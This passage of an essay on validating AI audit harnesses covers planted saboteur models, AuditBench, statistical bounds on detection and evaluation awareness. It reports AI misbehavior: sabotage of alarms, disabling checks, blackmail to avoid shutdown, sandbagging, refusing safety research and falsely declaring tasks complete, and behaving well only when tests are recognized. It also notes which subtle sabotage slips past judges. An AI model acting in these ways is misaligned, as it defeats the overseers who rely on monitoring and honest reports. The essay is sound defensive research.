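The average over all the tools varied in the same way. It was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the investigator less successful than chat alone did.

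The best tool probably succeeds partly because of how the failures were planted. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behavior may well write another one when it has to continue a text. Similarly, the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data, when the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation. This led the investigator to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs on the version that was trained on conversations and given the milder training against confession. A model that had picked up the same favoritism in some other way might not have produced such users.

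Results also depend on which behavior is planted. Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, helped it discover that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). But the same kind of transcripts made it worse at discovering that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64 runs, down from 60), apparently because it relied on Petri's leads instead of exploring.

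A pass with one kind of planted model is therefore good evidence only about models planted in a similar way. Suppose the monitoring team trains a saboteur on invented documents about a model that weakens alarms, and its audit identifies the saboteur in 18 of 20 attempts. With a second saboteur, trained on example transcripts, the audit succeeds in only 5 of 20. The team should report both results and base its plans on the lower one, because nobody knows which saboteur is more like a model that became dangerous by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues give similar advice about validating audit tools. The team could also check whether the judge was relying on confessions by deleting everything the saboteur says about its own motives, scoring the transcripts again, and seeing whether most of the flags disappear.

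These differences may be smaller for a harness that measures one named behavior. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran scenarios designed to bring out each planted behavior, all 56 models showed their planted behavior more than the original Llama did. The large differences appeared when an investigator had to find the behavior without knowing what to look for. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might do better on the difficult groups.

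### Traces that planting leaves behind

Planting a behavior can also change a model in unrelated ways, and a harness may detect those changes instead of the behavior. AuditBench had this problem at first. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for side effects and found that in about a fifth of them, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer.

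They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions. But these models sometimes made up facts, such as how many parameters they had, or went off topic.

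Other published known-bad models are damaged more widely. Many do well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but follow instructions less reliably than the models they came from and are worse at predicting ordinary web text. Most also lose preference coherence, meaning their choices between options become less decisive and consistent. In a smaller version of AuditBench based on Qwen3 14B, the model that defers to users formatted its reasoning correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before training.

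The smaller AuditBench models trained on documents also leak their training data unprompted. In 18,584 replies generated without the usual system prompt, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or company from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to what the user had asked. About half of the unrelated leaks also described the hidden behavior as established fact. That is roughly 3% of all replies (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5), or about 15 in a run of 500. An auditor who caught such a model might have done so only by reading one of these replies.

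How much this damage matters is disputed. One of AuditBench's developers attributes the broken reasoning to training the models without reasoning, in a chat format that had no place for it. The team left reasoning out because a model that reasons before it answers is harder to train to keep a secret. The developer also says that the main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, and expects other known-bad models that reason to have fewer such problems. Training on answers with the reasoning left empty has also badly damaged the larger Qwen3 32B, so the training method, rather than the planted behavior, seems to be at fault.

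A broader objection is that most of the evidence for damage is weak. On this view, the loss of preference coherence may be real, but the models are about as good at being assistants as before, and nobody built them to be normal assistants. They are poor tests for auditors because their quirks are too obvious.

The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help a team that wants to use these models as controls. A slightly lower score for following instructions would hardly affect a sabotage test, but a saboteur that keeps mentioning its own sabotage makes the test much too easy. A team can check for this by collecting transcripts in which neither the saboteur nor its benign counterpart did anything wrong and asking a judge which model produced each. If the judge does much better than chance, the saboteur is recognizable even when it behaves well, and some of the harness's success may come from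 that.

Leaks are also common outside AuditBench, even in models built to misbehave only in response to a trigger. A fairly simple search finds them. The auditor gives the known-bad model many short openings to continue, then measures how surprising each result is to that model and to an ordinary one. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave token i a probability of pᵢ, it is

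perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A low perplexity means the model predicted the text well. In an invented example, the sentence "this assistant quietly raises alarm thresholds" might have a perplexity of 60 under the ordinary model and 4 under the saboteur, while a sentence about the weather has 9 and 8. The auditor sorts the texts by the difference and reads those at the top, which would include the sentence about thresholds, with a gap of 56.

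For many public known-bad models, the search's top 10 or top 100 texts reveal the planted behavior, and some are word-for-word copies of training examples. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeds about 73% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for the previous best tool, and almost always succeeds on the document-trained models. But testers may learn little from this result about a model whose misbehavior didn't come from a small set of special documents. They could use the search to screen their own controls, since a saboteur that it exposes in the first ten texts is a poor test of an open-ended audit.

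### Making planted failures more realistic

Copying real incidents is probably the best place to start, because at least one harness or model has failed in that way before. A team that asks a language model for similar faults, as Meta does with ACH, should probably describe several incidents. In Wang and colleagues' study, the prompts that worked best contained six examples of real bugs along with the surrounding code.

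Planted failures copied from real incidents still can't represent incidents that nobody noticed. It helps to record how each fault was found. If an alarm or a failed test exposed it, the existing checks already cover something similar. If someone found it by accident, as Anthropic's staff did with a missing set of transcripts while preparing files for an outside evaluator, it deserves several planted failures modeled on it.

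Using several planting methods guards against relying on a harness that detects only failures planted in one way. For the monitoring service, the team might build one saboteur with a prompt, one with example transcripts and one with documents. It might then report the lowest of the three detection rates, because the average could hide a saboteur that usually went undetected.

A less direct method is to train a model on false news, for instance that the world is putting most of its AI into weapons, without showing it any misbehavior. Any misbehavior is then the model's own response to what it has learned, which seems closer to how a real problem might develop. But this kind of training is hard to control. In experiments, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, the planted models misbehaved much more in some scenarios than in others. All these methods are also limited because somebody decided in advance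 what kind of bad behavior or motive to plant.

Graded difficulty shows where detection starts to fail, which a single pass or fail can't do. Anthropic's blind audit couldn't do this either, because all its saboteurs were overt. The team could plant the same sabotage at several levels, with 50 transcripts at each. These results are invented:

| Planted act | Flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Switches off an alarm without explanation | 50 |
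| Switches off an alarm and calls it cleanup | 46 |
| Raises a threshold so far that the alarm can't go off | 29 |
| Raises a threshold by a tenth and gives a plausible reason | 5 |
| Makes a harmless change (negative control) | 4 |

The judge is reliable for the first two acts and catches the third a little more than half the time. It hardly distinguishes the fourth from a harmless change. The table can't show how subtle real sabotage would be.

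Controls that are harder to detect aren't necessarily more realistic. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults in programs, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The real faults all came from one program of about 6,000 lines, so this may not be true in general. Still, a harness that misses only the hardest controls may catch most real failures.

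Misbehavior that arose in ordinary training has no traces of planting. Some usable cases already exist. For example, o4-mini disabled an internal check instead of fixing a bug, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package while reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. A team can run its scorer on the transcript of such a case, or run the same model in the same situation again if the model is still available. As with any known-bad model, the team has to confirm the behavior outside the harness, perhaps by reading the whole episode and checking the server's logs.

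These cases are too few to cover much. Many involve cheating at a task, which may look quite different from a deliberate attempt to weaken oversight, and all come from models that somebody caught. Researchers could produce more cases by leaving a known flaw in an ordinary training process, such as a grader that rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, and seeing what the model learns. That would be expensive, and the model might learn nothing useful for the test, but it could also develop a behavior that nobody had thought to plant.

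## What a passed control does and does not certify

Suppose the monitoring team plants 60 new transcripts of sabotage that the harness's author has never seen. The harness flags all 60, and the original result of 0 flags in 500 episodes still stands. These results support a limit on how often the model committed sabotage of the planted kinds in these scenarios, but they don't show that the model is safe.

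### From 60 out of 60 to a rate

Let s be the harness's sensitivity to the planted kinds of sabotage. If the controls are independent, the harness catches all n of them with probability sⁿ. A harness with a sensitivity of 0.99 gets a perfect record on 60 controls 55% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.90 does so about 0.2% of the time. A perfect record therefore makes 0.90 very hard to believe, but it isn't enough to tell 0.99 from 1.

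A one-sided 95% confidence bound puts a number on this. It is the sensitivity at which a perfect record would have exactly a 5% chance, and solving sⁿ = 0.05 gives

s ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

| Controls, all caught | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.741 |
| 20 | 0.861 |
| 60 | 0.951 |
| 299 | 0.990 |

If the harness misses some controls, the team calculates the sensitivity at which it would have a 5% chance of catching at least as many as it did. For 57 caught out of 60, that sensitivity is 0.876, well below the observed 0.95.

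The same reasoning applies to the 500 episodes. If the harness would flag a share q of such episodes in the long run, the chance of no flags in 500 is (1 − q)^500, which falls to 5% when q is 0.60%. The harness flags at least 95.1% of the sabotage, so the rate of sabotage is at most

0.60% / 0.951 ≈ 0.63%.

Each of the two bounds can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A team that wants 95% confidence for the pair can use 0.025 instead of 0.05 in both calculations, which raises the limit to 0.78%.

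Suppose a test of 500 episodes puts an upper limit of 0.63% on the sabotage rate. If the model goes on to do a million similar maintenance jobs, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 6,300 acts of sabotage.

### When 60 controls are really six

A set of 60 controls is rarely made up of 60 independent ones. Suppose the team wrote six templates and made ten versions of each, changing only the names and dates. A harness that catches one version will probably catch the other nine, so the cautious choice is to count six controls. The bound on sensitivity then falls to 0.607, and the limit on the rate of sabotage rises to about 0.98%. The effective number of controls is probably between 6 and 60. Running each control three times measures how consistent the judge is, but it doesn't produce 180 independent controls.

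Episodes can repeat each other in the same way. If the 500 episodes are 20 runs of each of 25 scenarios, and the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the team has closer to 25 independent observations. From zero flags in 25 observations, the team can only conclude that the flag rate is at most 11%.

Refusals also reduce the number of episodes that can support some claims. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research in their scenarios. When the models worked without a user, they often used a tool to declare the task complete without attempting it. Suppose 200 of the 500 monitoring episodes ended that way. All 500 would count toward a claim about how often an assigned job ends in sabotage, but only 300 would count toward a claim about how often the model sabotages work it does. For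 the second claim, the upper limit on the flag rate rises from 0.60% to 0.99%.

The formula also holds only if nobody used the controls to adjust the harness. If the harness first caught 57 of the 60 controls and the team then fixed it until it caught all 60, the bound of 0.951 does not apply.

Real investigations often have far fewer than 60 known cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's wider scan for unauthorized access, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler first stage had flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again, which gives a lower bound on its sensitivity of only 0.473. Even that bound is generous, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where the same kind of misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If they count as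 one case, the bound is 0.05. The scan may well be much more sensitive than that, but finding these four incidents again can't establish it.

### Correcting for false alarms

Now suppose the harness had flagged 30 of the 500 episodes. Some of the flags could be false alarms, and some sabotage could have gone unflagged. Let r be the true rate of sabotage and c the specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that the harness leaves unflagged. The observed flag rate combines correct flags and false ones:

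observed rate = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

r = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With 6% of episodes flagged, a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the estimated sabotage rate is 0.04/0.78, or 5.1%. That is about 26 of the 500 episodes. The harness caught about 21 of them, and the other 9 or so flags were false alarms. If the team measured both rates on matched pairs, the denominator is the judge's paired discrimination. When it is zero, the flags don't help distinguish sabotaged episodes from clean ones, and the formula is undefined.

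The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true value were 0.96 and not 0.98, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, about half as much. An approximate standard error takes account of the uncertainty in all three measurements:

SE = √[o(1 − o)/N + r²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − r)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1),

where o is the observed rate, N the number of episodes, n₁ the number of planted bad cases and n₀ the number of harmless ones. With 500 episodes, 60 bad cases and 100 harmless ones, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 9.5%. More than half of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 harmless cases. With 1,000 of them, the interval would shrink to between 2.2% and 8.1%.

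The same values give a rate of −2.6% when applied to the original result of 0 in 500. This is a warning, though a team might round it up to zero. A harness that falsely flags 2% of harmless transcripts should raise about ten false alarms in 500, and the chance that it raises none is less than 1 in 20,000. Either the real transcripts are less likely to trigger false alarms than the harmless controls were, or flags are disappearing somewhere. The team should find out which before publishing the result.

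### Losses multiply from stage to stage

All of these calculations treat the harness as one detector with one sensitivity, although a case can be lost at any stage. Suppose that a known-bad model commits sabotage in 60% of the episodes, the transcript records 99% of those acts, the judge flags 90% of the recorded ones, and 80% of the flags reach the report:

0.60 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.43.

More than half the cases are lost, although no stage after the first looks alarming. Improving the judge from 0.90 to 1.00 would raise the total to only 0.48, while scenarios that drew out the behavior 90% of the time would raise it to 0.64.

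Planted transcripts test only the last two factors, whose product is 0.72. A scripted bad act also tests the recording, which brings the product to 0.71. Because the 60 controls were finished transcripts, the limit of 0.63% covers only sabotage that reached the transcript.

Each stage's pass rate has to be measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose a judge catches sabotage only in short transcripts, and a later filter keeps flags only on long ones. If half the planted transcripts are short, each stage scores 50% when tested separately. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but none of the planted transcripts reach the report. Running the same controls through all the stages together avoids this mistake.

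The first factor, 0.60, describes one known-bad model and may be quite wrong for another. If the tested model behaved like that saboteur, a clean report on 500 episodes would be practically impossible, so a clean report lets the team rule out sabotage that frequent. But few people would have suspected such blatant sabotage beforehand. A model that sabotaged one episode in 1,000 would still have about a 70% chance of producing a clean report.

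### Three claims that a pass might support

The narrowest claim is that the harness detects these particular faults. A pass nearly proves this if someone has verified the controls and the claim names the exact versions of the harness and the judge. The main thing missing is repetition, because a judge that flags a certain transcript only 80% of the time will probably look reliable after one run, and has a 33% chance of flagging it in all of five runs.

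A team usually wants to make the broader claim that the harness detects a whole class of faults. This requires a written definition of the class, controls spread across it, and some reason to think the planted cases resemble natural ones. In the monitoring example, the class might be any change that keeps an alarm from reaching the staff. If 50 of the 60 controls switch an alarm off and 10 raise a threshold, the bound for raised thresholds is 0.741, rather than the 0.951 for all 60 controls. If none of the controls redirects alarms to an address that nobody reads, the pass provides no direct evidence about redirection.

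A broad class name can hide gaps in what a harness detects. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report on models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers. Their best-known example of agentic misalignment a year earlier was a model blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. A harness could catch every planted case of blackmail and still have no rule for mislabeling. Its team could then claim that it detects blackmail, but not that it detects agentic misalignment in general.

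The broadest claim is that the tested model is safe. This claim requires that the scenarios cover the situations the model will encounter in use, that the model behave in use as it does in the tests, and that any remaining misbehavior be unlikely to cause serious harm. Controls on a harness do not directly test any of these conditions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how much other evidence such a claim needs. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight numbered claims. One is that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and is still unknown to the company. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and an alignment assessment. Tests of behavior are mainly part of the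 alignment assessment. Other claims concern whether the models are capable of acting covertly, whether safeguards would limit the harm, and whether the company has considered all the important threats. Better controls would make the assessment more convincing and could also support claims about monitoring, but the rest of the argument would need its own evidence.

### Models that recognize a test

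A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them can pass any number of them, and a perfect scorer would correctly report that it did nothing wrong. Let t be the share of test episodes in which the model behaves well only because it has recognized the test, and let u be its rate of sabotage when it believes the work is real. The rate in the tests is then u(1 − t). Since the monitoring team has limited that rate to 0.63%,

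u ≤ 0.63% / (1 − t).

The upper limit on the rate of real sabotage is about 1.3% if t is 0.5, 6.3% if t is 0.9, and 63% if t is 0.99. If t is 1, meaning the model always recognizes the test, there is no limit. A perfect scorer would only lower the numerator from 0.63% to 0.60%. Running more episodes would also lower the numerator, but it would not change t.

Nobody has a good way to measure t, although researchers can measure whether models are *able* to recognize tests. Souly and colleagues collected records of real coding sessions by UK AISI staff and ran similar tasks in their simulated environment. When asked which records came from a test, models did little better than guessing, and the best model's accuracy was only 62%. But the same models could tell the sabotage scenarios from the real sessions, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the work was and how much was at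 stake.

Better simulation can remove clues in the environment that it's a test, such as tool results that look fake, but it can't do much about clues in the task itself. Few real jobs offer a chance to undermine safety research, so a model has good reason to be suspicious of one that does. This matters a lot if real opportunities arise during work that looks routine. It matters less if the same job would look equally suspicious in real use, because the model might then behave as it did in the test.

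When it could reason first, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Neither number is an estimate of t, because a model may mention a test and carry on as if the work were real, which Souly and colleagues often saw, or recognize a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues had no access to its reasoning.

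In Souly and colleagues' method, the model running the test can return to an earlier point and try again, which it often does after the tested model refuses or becomes suspicious. Counting only the final attempt therefore gives a lower rate of suspicion than counting all of them. The tested model could also still be suspicious in the final attempt, but in a way that is harder to see, though Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor with current models. They report results for the final attempt, for any attempt and for the average of all attempts.

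Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the test measures help explain the difference. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, including Claude Mythos 5's malicious upload, the test instructions said the models were in a simulation. Believing that nothing is real can evidently make harmful actions seem acceptable to a model.

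Other experiments gave models a memo saying either that they were being evaluated or that they were in production, and this made almost no difference to how often they misbehaved. With a memo saying that reviewers would examine their actions, the models mentioned being evaluated in 60% to 87% of runs. So awareness of a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. But a memo is a weak way to test this, because a model may not believe a memo saying it is in production.

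This evidence shows that a clean test result can't rule out that a model is hiding sabotage by behaving well in tests, but it doesn't show that current models are doing this. Test results may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its test also tended to do better in production. But a good ranking doesn't show that a model is safe, since even the best model in a group could be dangerous.

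In its Risk Report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also says that its measurements of this awareness are imperfect and that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think. Kumari adds that a model could sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Evaluation awareness can therefore weaken evidence about what a model can do as well as what it is inclined to do.

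Evidence from real use is the most direct remedy, because it doesn't depend on a test seeming real. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations of models in production and with AI agents that search for misbehavior. The monitoring team could check a random sample of real maintenance jobs for weakened alarms. Such evidence also has limits, because sabotage may be rare and a model may behave better wherever it expects monitoring.

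### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's outside assessment of how much this evidence is worth. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this is correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

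Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the conclusion, but not that the tests established it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. A positive control checks for the same ability to detect problems, but in a single harness instead of a whole risk assessment.

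An invented calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would get a clean assessment 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would also get one 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6%.

If a dangerous model would get a clean result just 5% of the time, the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous falls to 0.6%. The assessment looks the same in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only with evidence about its sensitivity. A model that recognizes tests lowers that sensitivity, and planted transcripts can't reveal the drop.

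METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities will become weaker as models improve, and it depends on ability tests that a model might deliberately fail. It is still a reasonable basis for judging current models, because a model that deliberately failed the tests would also have to hide its abilities consistently across a great deal of ordinary work.

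METR's review also drew on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument but did not run new tests on its models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during that process.

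### What a failed control shows

A passed control only raises a lower bound, but a single failed control can prove that the harness has a defect. Before concluding that it does, the team has to confirm that the planted act was really harmful, that it entered the harness intact and that the expected answer was right. The disputed answers in the EnvOS tests show why this check matters.

How serious a missed control is depends on where the case was lost. If ordinary code dropped a flag, it will drop it every time the same conditions occur, so one example is enough to establish the fault. A judge's verdict, however, involves chance. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 60 controls, so a single miss is expected and the overall miss rate is more informative. Rerunning the missed control several times would show whether the judge always misses it or missed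 it by chance.

A failed control doesn't show that the tested model misbehaved. If the harness misses a planted transcript in which a threshold was raised, the result of 0 in 500 is no longer good evidence that the model left the thresholds alone, but the model may still have done so. If the fault is in the scorer or a later stage, the team can repair it and rescore the saved transcripts. If the fault is in the recording, the evidence may be gone, and the team has to rerun the episodes.

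### What to include in a report of control results

A reader needs enough detail to decide which of the three claims the results support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document how they configured each test so that others can reproduce it. The table adds details specific to controls, with entries from the monitoring example.

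| Item | Entry for the monitoring service |
|---|---|
| The claim | A limit on how often the model switches off alarms or raises thresholds in these maintenance jobs |
| Versions and dates | The harness code, the judge, its instructions, the software that serves it, and the tested model |
| Number and origin of controls | 60 planted transcripts from six templates, by someone who did not write the harness |
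| Exposure | The harness's author had not seen them, and nobody used them to adjust the harness |
| Where they entered | Just before scoring, so they don't test the scenarios, the model run or the recording |
| Verification | How the team confirmed that each planted act was harmful and each clean parent harmless |
| Results for bad cases | 60 of 60 flagged, with a sensitivity of at least 0.951, or 0.607 if each template counts once |
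| Results for harmless cases | The number tested, the number flagged and the resulting specificity |
| Episodes | 500 run and 0 flagged, with separate counts for refusals, unscored episodes and episodes in which the trigger never reached the model |
| Limit on the rate | 0.63%, or 0.98% if each template counts once, with a joint confidence of at least 90% |
| Failed controls | Every failure, including those the team has since fixed, and what it changed |
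| Test recognition | How often the model mentioned a test in any attempt, and whether reviewers could read its reasoning |
| Known gaps | Kinds of sabotage that nobody planted, such as redirecting alarms to an unused address |
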